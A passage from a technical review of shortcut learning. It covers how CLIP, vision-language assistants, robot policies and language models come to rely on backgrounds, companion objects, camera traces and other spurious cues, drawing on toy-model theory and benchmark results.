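STRANGE-Bench gives one reason for caution. When an object appeared alone, DINOv3 fine-tuned on standard photographs scored 91.3 on ordinary backgrounds and 92.0 on unusual ones. It scored 88.6 when the object appeared with four typical companion objects and 48.0 with four atypical ones. The fine-tuned network was thus very sensitive to companion objects but hardly sensitive to the background. But when Gairola and colleagues left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, changing the background alone produced a gap of 10.8 points. The unusual backgrounds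 may also have been mild, since the instructions asked only for an "unusual or unexpected environment" without naming one.

No published study appears to have counted how often objects and settings appear together across a web-scale collection and compared those counts with accuracy. Bersch and colleagues come closest to a graded test. They replaced the original object in each photograph with another and used the weights of ten ImageNet classifiers to measure the distance between the two objects' classes. In all 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest classes than for the nearest. Most of the decline came from natural scenes, while in human environments accuracy more often rose with distance.

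These distances don't measure how often classes appear together, since two classes can be close because they look alike, even if one rarely appears in the other's surroundings. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance with CLIP's text embeddings or a dictionary-like database of word meanings, the curves had a different shape. Relations between words may therefore be a poor substitute for visual relations between objects and scenes.

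Wang and colleagues came closest to actual counts by tallying the backgrounds in 100 search results for each animal in CounterAnimal. Their tally does not account for how common each background is overall. Arctic foxes appeared about equally often on snow (23) and grass (26), which seemed inconsistent with CLIP's higher accuracy on snow. But if grass were four times as common as snow in the whole collection, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of Arctic foxes would be 1.3 higher with snow than with grass. Counting how often each background appears overall could therefore show that some apparent exceptions are consistent with CLIP's accuracy.

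Captions alone would give unreliable counts, because people often don't mention the setting. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) measures how often 146 visual concepts appear in LAION-400M captions, and reports that animals and objects appear more often than emotions or personal traits. Counting cows on beaches would require a program that recognises scenes in the images themselves, as RAM++ does for objects.

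### The cost of covering every combination

If robustness depended on pair coverage, making a model robust to every background would require a vast amount of training data. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion sets of three, while LAION-400M has 400 million captions, most of which repeat common pairs. Uselis and colleagues show that most possible combinations of even ordinary adjectives and nouns, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", have few or no examples in LAION-400M.

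Covering 1,000 objects in 1,000 settings with 100 photographs of each pair would take 100 million photographs. Uselis and colleagues found that two combinations per value (here, each object or setting) can be enough, which would reduce the total to 2,000 pairs and 200,000 photographs. But they assume that the network already represents an image as the sum of its parts. In their experiments, networks trained on data with little variety learned misleading cues instead. The smaller set would therefore be enough only after a network has learned from many different combinations.

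Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often each object appears, which takes much less work because the work grows with the number of objects instead of the number of pairs. More photographs of rare animals should improve the object evidence for them. But if 95% of the new photographs show the animal in its usual habitat, the ideal context weight will be as high as before.

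## Theory and training on deliberately biased data

Nobody knows exactly how often cows appear in pastures across a web collection, so it is hard to say how much weight a model trained on it should give to the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing how strongly objects and backgrounds are correlated in the training data. They can then calculate or measure how the weight a model gives to the background changes with that correlation.

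### One object and one background

Wang and colleagues proved their theorem about CLIP's training method for a very simple case. Suppose every image shows a cow (y = 1) or a camel (y = −1), in a pasture (a = 1) or on a beach (a = −1). In the training data, the background matches the animal (a = y) with probability p. Each image and its caption contain two numbers:

- an object feature, equal to y plus random variation with variance σ²;
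- a background feature, equal to μa plus random variation with a smaller variance, τ².

The background has strength μ, and the object has an average strength of 1. Each encoder is linear, meaning it multiplies its input by a matrix, and is trained with a simplified version of CLIP's objective.

After training, the similarity between an image and a caption is a sum of products of their features, each weighted by how strongly the two features vary together in the training data. A class description such as "a photo of a cow" gives the animal but no background. The score in favour of "cow" is therefore proportional to

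S = (1 + σ²) · (object feature) + μ(2p − 1) ·

For a cow on a beach, the average of S is 1 + σ² − μ²(2p − 1). If this is negative, the encoders classify most cows on beaches as camels.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- p is very close to 1;
- the object feature varies more than the background feature;
- the background is strong, with μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2;
- the inputs have at least as many dimensions, roughly, as there are training examples.

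With high probability, the error rate on mismatched images is then at least 1 − Φ(κ), minus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²)

As p approaches 1, κ is zero or negative, so the error rate is at least about 50%.

The published proof wrongly gives the background a weight of 2μp − 1 instead of μ(2p − 1). The two are equal only when μ = 1. It also gives a mismatched background an average of −1 instead of −μ. The conclusion still holds when p is close to 1, because the corrected condition, μ ≥ √(1 + σ²), is weaker than the published one. But the errors matter for broad data. At p = 50%, the background carries no information about the animal, so its weight should be zero. The published weight is μ − 1, which would let a strong background affect the answer.

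The table shows accuracy on mismatched images under the corrected formula, with σ = 1 and almost no variation in the background. These figures are not in the paper.

| Background matches the animal | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 69.1% | 45.0% | 15.9% |
| 95% | 70.9% | 49.5% | 21.2% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The result depends on both p and μ. Broad training data lowers p, which lowers the weight on the background, as it does for the ideal learner in the toy model. The encoders get most mismatched images right once p falls below about 94% with μ = 1.5, or below 75% with μ = 2. Adding images without changing p has almost no effect on the weights.

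The theorem therefore shows that CLIP's objective does not by itself keep a model from using a strong, reliable shortcut, but it doesn't establish that web data contains such shortcuts for most animals. The accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal are evidence that CLIP uses some background cues, but they don't measure p or μ.

### How detailed captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with almost the same mathematics. They also assume that p is close to 1, but they give the object and the background equal strength (the μ = 1 column of the table). CLIP's method then gets 69% of mismatched images right, and at least 81% when half the images are mismatched. The best possible score is about 84%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data gets at most a third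 of mismatched images right.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions. If captions describe each cow's colour, shape and pose, the encoders have to distinguish one cow from another, which adds σ² to the weight on the object. If the captions only say "cow", that term disappears and accuracy on mismatched images falls from 69% to 50%, or to about 11% if the background strength is also raised to 1.5. Captions that describe variation in the background have almost no effect, because they don't change how the background and the object vary together.

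Captions can also help a model learn about one class from images of another. In Xue and colleagues' example, every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some photographs labelled "wolf" have bare trees in the background. An ordinary classifier learns nothing about trees from an image labelled "wolf", but CLIP can learn that trees need not be green if the image's caption mentions the bare tree.

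Their second theorem makes this precise for 2m classes. Each class has an object feature of strength 1 and a shortcut of strength α, and both also appear at β times their usual strength in the other classes, where they are unrelated. CLIP's method classifies every test image correctly if

β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

When the shortcut is ten times as strong as the object (α = 10) and β = 1/3, this requires nearly 3,600 classes if the captions mention everything. With twice as many classes, the captions need to mention only about half of the incidental details. An ordinary classifier with the same α and β scores at most 60%, however many classes there are. General variety could make a model robust in this way without covering particular pairs, because the useful images come from other classes.

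Xue and colleagues tested the role of captions with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 were on shades of blue and 99.5% of the digits from 5 to 9 on shades of red. The test set paired digits and colours at random. Contrastive training beat ordinary training only when the captions were specific about the digit, and being specific about the shade made little difference, as the theory predicts.

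They also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using real photographs and captions. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet. However, the contrastive models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers on the shifted images and less accurate on the standard ones, so their advantage was only relative to their standard accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than one might expect. Fang and colleagues, moreover, found no such advantage from training on real Flickr captions. Many Flickr titles probably don't describe an object's appearance in much detail, so the theory's assumption of detailed captions may not hold for them.

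Neither theorem establishes how CLIP behaves on real photographs, because neither research group measured the relative strength of objects and backgrounds or how fully web captions describe the objects.

### Planted colours

Wang and colleagues tested their theory with ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour, and the other 20% were spread over ten other colours. The test set put each class on eight different colours, apparently the main training colours of the other classes. They trained OpenAI's CLIP models further on the training images, either with CLIP's own objective or as ordinary classifiers.

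| Network | Further training | Accuracy, training colours | Accuracy, changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| | Contrastive, captions name the object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| | Contrastive, captions name the object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| | Ordinary supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| | Contrastive, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
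| | Contrastive, captions name the object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| | Ordinary supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Contrastive training had no consistent advantage over supervised training. When the captions named only the object, it scored higher for one of the two networks and lower for the other. Most of the scores were far below the 11% expected from guessing, so the networks were predicting the wrong class from the colour.

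The zero-shot models lost less than two points when the colours changed. CLIP learned to associate a bus with purple, for example, only during the further training. Web pretraining had left it insensitive to these colours, but it still learned the new shortcut.

A correlation of 80% is a strong cue when there are nine classes, even though it seems far from the theorem's p close to 1. If the ten other colours included those planted for other classes, each would appear in about 2% of a class's images. The planted colour would then favour its own class over any other by 40 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for the pasture that appears with 95% of cows. If the ten colours excluded those planted for other classes, the planted colour would be a perfect cue. ColoredCOCO therefore does not show that contrastive training picks up weak correlations.

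In a second test, Wang and colleagues used handwritten digits and replaced the captions with codes that perfectly identified the digit and the colour, in case CLIP's text encoder had been the problem. They varied how often each cue matched the label in training, then tested on images where the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. The last column gives the score of an ideal learner that weighs each cue by its log-odds and guesses when the cues cancel out. This score assumes that the digit is as reliable in the test as in training.

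| Digit matches label | Colour matches label in training | Contrastive | Supervised | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.9% | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 75% | 43.2% | 43.8% | 42.5% |
| 75% | 90% | 16.4% | 17.1% | 10.0% |

Both methods came close to the ideal learner, which Wang and colleagues did not calculate. This is good evidence that models give a background more weight when it correlates more strongly with the label, so broader data can lower that weight without a change in the training method.

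The comparison is less informative about captions. With perfect codes, contrastive training is equivalent to ordinary classification of both the digit and the colour. The codes also treat all images of a digit as identical, and ColoredCOCO's captions name the object without describing it. Both tests therefore leave out the detail that Xue and colleagues credit for CLIP's robustness, so even their theory would predict little or no advantage.

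### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

The larger CLIP networks tested on CounterAnimal lost fewer percentage points on unusual backgrounds. But in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found on two datasets that larger networks can do worse when the training data contains planted shortcuts. They gave rare groups extra weight in training, so that waterbirds on land, for example, counted as much in total as waterbirds on water.

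In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and networks could use gender as a shortcut. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and enlarged only the classifier on top, and worst-group error rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

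Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training images follow the shortcut, and that the object cue is noisier and is wrong for 160. A large network can fit all the images by using the shortcut and memorising 50 exceptions, or by using the object and memorising 160. Training tends to find the solution that needs less memorising, which here is the shortcut. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, and errors on them raise the training loss sharply because of their extra weight, so it has to use the object.

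The harm from size appears only under certain conditions:

- the network can fit all of its training data;
- the shortcut holds for a large majority of the images;
- the shortcut is a cleaner signal than the object;
- rare groups have extra weight (without it, small networks also do badly on the worst group).

A theorem by Sagawa and colleagues, which Xue and colleagues use as the benchmark for ordinary classifiers, assumes that the shortcut holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 images. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding images, larger networks did better on the worst group. On CelebA, balancing kept only 3.4% of the images but cut worst-group error to 15.1%.

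CLIP's training probably does not meet these conditions. It gives no extra weight to cows on beaches, and a model is unlikely to memorise billions of captioned images. Under the memorisation argument, better object recognition could also lower the context weight. If the object cue in the example were wrong for only 20 images instead of 160, using the object would require less memorising than using the shortcut.

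### Object features with the wrong weights

The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds learned to recognise the birds even when they relied on the background. The networks relied on it because their last layer, which adds up features to produce a score for each class, gave too much weight to the features for land and water.

Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a new last layer on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%. In the toy model, retraining the last layer lowers the context weight without changing the features that provide the object evidence.

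Kirichenko and colleagues also tried an extreme case, in which the top half of each image showed an easy digit and the bottom half showed a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on some mismatched images. A new last layer could still identify digits and clothing in the bottom half with high accuracy, but it was less successful with cars and trucks. A perfect shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning a much harder object well.

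CLIP also seems to learn both dependable object features and shortcuts, as *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) concludes. It reports about 42% zero-shot accuracy on spiders against a beach when the only other answer was "crab". To reduce the effect of the shortcuts, it adjusts the text prompt for each test image. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead edits the model. It splits the weights in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 into 4,096 components, uses a language model to rate how closely each one relates to backgrounds or locations, and sets the highly rated ones to zero. This made CLIP more robust on Waterbirds without retraining.

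A new last layer can also make a model less robust, as OpenAI found when it fitted one to CLIP for ImageNet. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), the same step sharply reduced CLIP's effective robustness to misleading cues. The encoder did not change, so the loss came from how the new layer weighted the encoder's features. Differences between zero-shot CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers may therefore partly reflect the last layer rather than what the networks can recognise.

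### What pretraining can repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons a fine-tuned model might fail. The test images may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, as when a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs has to classify night-time ones. Or they may resemble the fine-tuning data, but that data may have contained a misleading correlation, such as 90% of cats being indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors.

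They prove for a simple linear classifier that pretraining helps only with unfamiliar images. If the fine-tuning examples vary only in certain directions, the final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ at right angles to those directions)

where w₀ is the set of weights from pretraining and w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Suppose the fine-tuning photographs vary in animal and setting but were all taken by day. Fine-tuning then determines the weights on animal and setting, whatever the model learned before. Only the weight on darkness remains from pretraining.

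Experiments with real networks gave similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, on altered versions of ImageNet. When the fine-tuning images had a colour tint that predicted the class, pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to images where the tint was misleading. When the tint appeared only in the test images, pretraining helped substantially. It also helped with upside-down images, but not with a change in how common each class was.

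This explains the ColoredCOCO results, where CLIP lost its initial robustness to colour once the training data linked colour to class. It also fits Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that pretraining helped with photographs from new wildlife cameras, though a new camera site can involve both kinds of failure.

The two problems need different remedies, and combining the remedies can work better than using either alone. On satellite images from later years, pretraining and last-layer retraining corrected mostly different mistakes, and using both corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also made a small set of CelebA photographs in which every person appeared twice, once with blond hair and once without. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images, all of women, was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. A few well-chosen images can therefore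 work better than a large, varied but biased set for removing a known shortcut.

These results concern fine-tuned models. Zero-shot CLIP has no fine-tuning data, so any misleading correlations it has learned come from pretraining.

### Adding the missing pairs

Roder and Schweighofer widened the coverage of a biased dataset. Their method, AutoBackSwap, first trains a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using 287 labelled images for Waterbirds. It then fills in the hole that each object leaves and pastes the objects onto random backgrounds while the classifier trains.

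The most revealing test removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with AutoBackSwap. Last-layer retraining reached only 15.1%, because it needs examples that break the correlation between bird and background. The pasted images did not have to look realistic, since filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only a few points.

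So adding the missing pairs can remove most of the failure without any new photographs of birds. But the swapping also made the background useless for predicting the class, so the gain could come either from the model giving less weight to context or from training on a wider range of pairs. The same ambiguity applies to Gairola and colleagues' pasted objects. Separating the two explanations would require adding only some of the missing pairs and testing on the rest, which Roder and Schweighofer did not do.

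Roder and Schweighofer also tested zero-shot CLIP. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5%, far below what Rubinstein and colleagues found for two CLIP models, so the choice of network or class descriptions probably matters a great deal. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%. In one version of that test, CLIP scored 90.3%, while a classifier trained on the biased pictures scored 34.5%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP did well because dogs are common in web images and these breeds have no strong link to particular settings. The abundance of dog images could have helped CLIP recognize the breeds or shown it the breeds in more settings, and the lack of a strong link would make it rely less on the background.

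## Shortcuts in multimodal assistants, language models and robots

The explanations for CLIP's resistance to background changes also predict how other models should handle other shortcuts. If larger models rely less on shortcuts in general, they should also rely less on rare shortcuts and on new ones that later training introduces. If broad data helps mainly by covering more combinations, larger models should still fail on combinations missing from their data. If the ideal context weight correctly describes how models use context, their reliance on a cue should depend on how well it predicts the answer in the training data, regardless of model size.

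### Absent objects in familiar surroundings

The earlier results for the multimodal assistant LLaVA, including its dependence on PMI and its small gap on CounterAnimal, could come from either its image network or its language model. Asking about an object that isn't in the picture is a useful test of how much a model relies on context, because the picture has no evidence from the object itself to offset the background.

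*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) used three kinds of image for this test: images with the object masked and the background left in place, images with the object painted over so that the picture looked natural, and photographs that never contained the object but did contain things that often accompany it. The researchers asked a question about each image, such as "Is there a cat in the image?"

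The original model (apparently LLaVA-1.6-7B, which the next analysis in the paper uses) wrongly answered "yes" for 56–65% of the images. The researchers then applied PURGE, an unlearning method that trains a model to stop giving certain answers. They tried three versions, each with a different way of choosing the training examples.

| Test images | Original model | PURGE with masked images | PURGE with the model's own mistakes | PURGE with photographs sorted by context |
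|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object masked | 61.2% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Object painted over | 64.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Only the usual companions | 56.0% | 14.9% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

A mask can give away the shape of the missing object, but this can't explain the 56% on photographs that never contained it.

PURGE left the image network unchanged but adjusted its connection to the language model and a small set of weights added to that model. So the assistant could make far fewer false reports with the same visual features, much as a new last layer made networks more robust on Waterbirds.

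On POPE, a standard set of yes-or-no questions about objects, training with masked images raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 67.2% to 93.7%. Its share of "yes" answers also rose, from 37.3% to 46.2%, so the improvement did not come from answering "no" more often. The original scores imply that LLaVA-1.6 falsely reported about 20% of absent objects on POPE's random questions, compared with 56–65% when the image showed the absent object's usual surroundings.

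The paper says that the test does not establish "a unique causal origin for the learned associations". It suggests that the correlation comes from objects and contexts that often occur together, and that how a model learns to represent images and text determines whether the correlation becomes a shortcut. The test shows a high context weight in one small assistant, but it can't show whether more data or a larger model would lower that weight. Newer assistants of similar size did somewhat better on the paper's other tests, though the improvement was not steady. On a test with edited pictures, the rate of false reports was 12.9% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 7.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.6% for Qwen3.5-9B.

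### Unlikely objects and misleading cues

Context can also make a model miss an object that is there. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, took 50 POPE questions and kept the photographs but changed the objects they asked about. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell from an F1 score of 100 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 98 to 58. (F1 combines misses and false reports, and guessing would score about 50.)

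Li and colleagues attribute the drop to context because the photographs did not change. However, the questions were about different objects, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a bat on any background. Their full benchmark of 2,000 questions has the same problem because, when it asks about objects that are present, it chooses them from the smaller half of those in each photograph.

On that benchmark, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B 79.6. The published figures imply that GPT-5 missed about 30% of the present objects and falsely reported about 14% of the absent ones. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but it is probably much larger than Qwen3-VL-8B, so these scores are some evidence against a general benefit of scale. But the comparison may be unfair to GPT-5, because Li and colleagues used it to pick present objects that seemed unlikely given the names of the other objects.

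Their results are also a reason to be cautious about the PURGE study. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49 of their 50 original POPE questions correctly, but the PURGE researchers measured its accuracy on POPE at only 79.1% before unlearning. Although the samples differ, a gap this large suggests that the way the PURGE researchers asked the questions made the original models seem less accurate than they were.

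Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, compared assistants of different sizes on a wider range of shortcuts. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as ski poles making a walker look like a skier. They then generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for one of three assistants. These are the June 2025 scores for two pairs of models:

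| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated pictures with a misleading cue | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 73.1% | 42.6% | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 78.2% | 38.1% | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 79.8% | 42.8% | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 77.6% | 42.4% | 1.55 |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but worse on misleading ones, and the two Qwen models were about equal. The log-odds figures, which are not in the paper, are rough because the two columns use different questions and guessing would score about 41%. Still, there is no sign that the larger models relied less on these cues.

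Training on other shortcuts did help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures covering some of the cues and tested it on real photographs with the others. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, whereas fine-tuning on ordinary questions gave 34.4%. They conclude that a model can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, which would make it more robust to cues that its fine-tuning data does not cover.

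However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The fine-tuned model may be giving less weight to a useful cue, which the toy model predicts would cause some loss. Or it may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because the cue suggested a wrong answer in every training picture. Testing it on the matching pictures without the cue would help separate these explanations.

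### Results for assistants released in 2026

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports scores for newer assistants. One part of the benchmark consists of open-ended questions with a false premise about the picture, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Models are scored out of 100 on how often they decline to answer and how well they explain why. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.0 and the older GPT-4o scored 58.3. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the score rose from 29.5 with 2 billion parameters to 86.0 with 8 billion, then fell to 54.8 with 30 billion.

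These results fit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are not reliably more robust, but the analogy with backgrounds is loose because the misleading cue is in the question. The scores may also depend heavily on how a model words its answers. On answerable questions with a false premise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.3 in yes-or-no form and 21.8 in open-ended form. The much older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 28.0 in open-ended form, though it probably did not understand the pictures better.

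*MissingBench-Verified* (2026), also from July, tests something closer to background shift. It uses real photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, so that the rest of the object acts as the context, and finds that assistants often say the missing part is visible.

No published test appears to show how the strongest assistants released since summer 2026 handle objects in unusual settings. The older results may not apply to them.

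### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. A simple classifier can use an image network's output to estimate a picture's camera make or compression level. These traces can help predict what a picture shows. In LAION, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

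The traces also affect what the networks recognise. Stojnić and colleagues took a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, and searched for a matching subject photographed with another type. They compared how often the search succeeded when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph and when they came from a different type. A network unaffected by the type of camera would succeed equally often in both cases.

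Four kinds of network were more sensitive to the traces when trained on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, than when trained on the usual 1,000 classes. But training on the larger version reduced the accuracy they lost when backgrounds changed. So broader training data can reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. One likely reason for the greater sensitivity to the traces is that compression settings are more closely associated with the classes in the larger version. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association was 0.067, compared with 0.047 in the smaller version.

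The training recipes also differed slightly, so Stojnić and colleagues ran two controlled experiments. In the first, they assigned a compression setting to each ImageNet class and varied how many of the class's images used it. The more closely class and compression setting were linked, the more sensitive the network became to compression. It also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and camera make, which they had not manipulated.

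In the second, they trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. The association between subject and camera settings was 0.396 in the first set, 0.255 in the second (a random sample) and 0.166 in the third. Interference with recognition was consistently greatest in models trained on the first set and tended to be least in those trained on the third.

The result supports the prediction that a model relies more on a cue when the correlation is stronger. However, Stojnić and colleagues strengthened the correlation by choosing each camera setting's most common subjects. This also changed the mix of subjects, which may explain part of the result.

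The experiments do not isolate the effect of network size, but the training method clearly matters, since randomly blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. The shortcut arises much as reliance on backgrounds does, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to removing it. A camera trace covers the object as well as its surroundings, so masking cannot separate the trace from the object.

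### Robots trained on separate collections

A robot policy is a network that converts camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recorded episodes from different laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three such policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried instead to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different laboratory's data.

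Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the data. Each laboratory's collection has little variety, and the collections barely overlap, which they call fragmentation. A camera viewpoint can therefore reveal which collection an episode came from, and so which tasks are likely. They measure the link between task and viewpoint by their normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it is

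Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and Ī = 0.33.

This fall in Ī can mislead in the same way as attribution shares. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies the collection perfectly and provides exactly one bit of information about the task. Ī falls only because it is divided by a greater variety. Removing the shortcut itself requires overlap between the collections.

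In simulation, however, variety within collections did help. Xing and colleagues paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested policies on the combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. With little variety, the policies relied on the viewpoint and always failed. A wider range of viewpoints reduced this reliance in all three policies tested, including π0, which had been pretrained on large robot datasets. General variety can therefore help with missing combinations, although wider ranges also bring the two sets of viewpoints closer together.

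More varied training data can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero. Adding sketches of only some classes worsened CLIP's performance for a similar reason.

In the most informative experiment, which used a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B, then swapped the viewpoints. People rated how strongly the robot tended to perform the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction.

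| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut rating (lower is better) | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped most even though it supplied neither missing pair, so pair coverage alone cannot explain the improvement. The new recordings made the viewpoint a less reliable guide to the task, and the robot stopped using it, which suggests that broader data lowered the context weight. A control with the same number of extra recordings from the original pairs would strengthen the case.

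A viewpoint is much like a background such as a pasture, because both are settings that happen to accompany the right answer. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning on a few tasks, whereas CLIP learned from millions of captioned images.

Large-scale pretraining did not prevent similar failures in newer policies. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, fine-tuned four pretrained policies on simulated tasks and then added irrelevant objects to the table. In a coffee-making task, the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 90% to 58%. When fine-tuning also guided the policy's attention towards the robot and relevant objects, the success rate fell only from 92% to 85%. This smaller drop suggests that the extra objects getting in the robot's way was not the main problem.

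### Counterexamples in language models

Research on language models gave early evidence that pretraining helps a model learn from rare exceptions. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When the first sentence contains all the words of the second, the second usually follows. But "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists". HANS, a separate test, contains many such exceptions.

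| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Larger models and more pretraining text both helped, but MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples include 727 exceptions like those in HANS, where every word overlaps but the answer is "no". Tu, Lalwani and colleagues removed training examples with the answer "no", starting with those that had the most overlap. Most pretrained models then fell to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples did little harm. Pretraining had helped the models learn more from a few exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions in the training data.

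This supports the coverage explanation, but removing the exceptions also makes the shortcut more reliable, so an ideal learner would rely on it more. The number of exceptions needed depends on how hard they are. On a second task, where word order decided whether two questions meant the same thing, 247 exceptions were not enough for pretraining to give a clear benefit.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models, the versions of the assistant Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three versions learned from the same fine-tuning examples, which contain accidental patterns. In one pattern, answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian are unusually short. Of the three versions, the smallest followed the three tested patterns most consistently, but all had clearly learned them, and the tendency to follow them did not decline steadily with size.

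*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) likewise found only inconclusive signs that model size helps. It tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with misleading patterns planted in 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning data. Accuracy often fell with more misleading examples, but sometimes it stayed level or rose.

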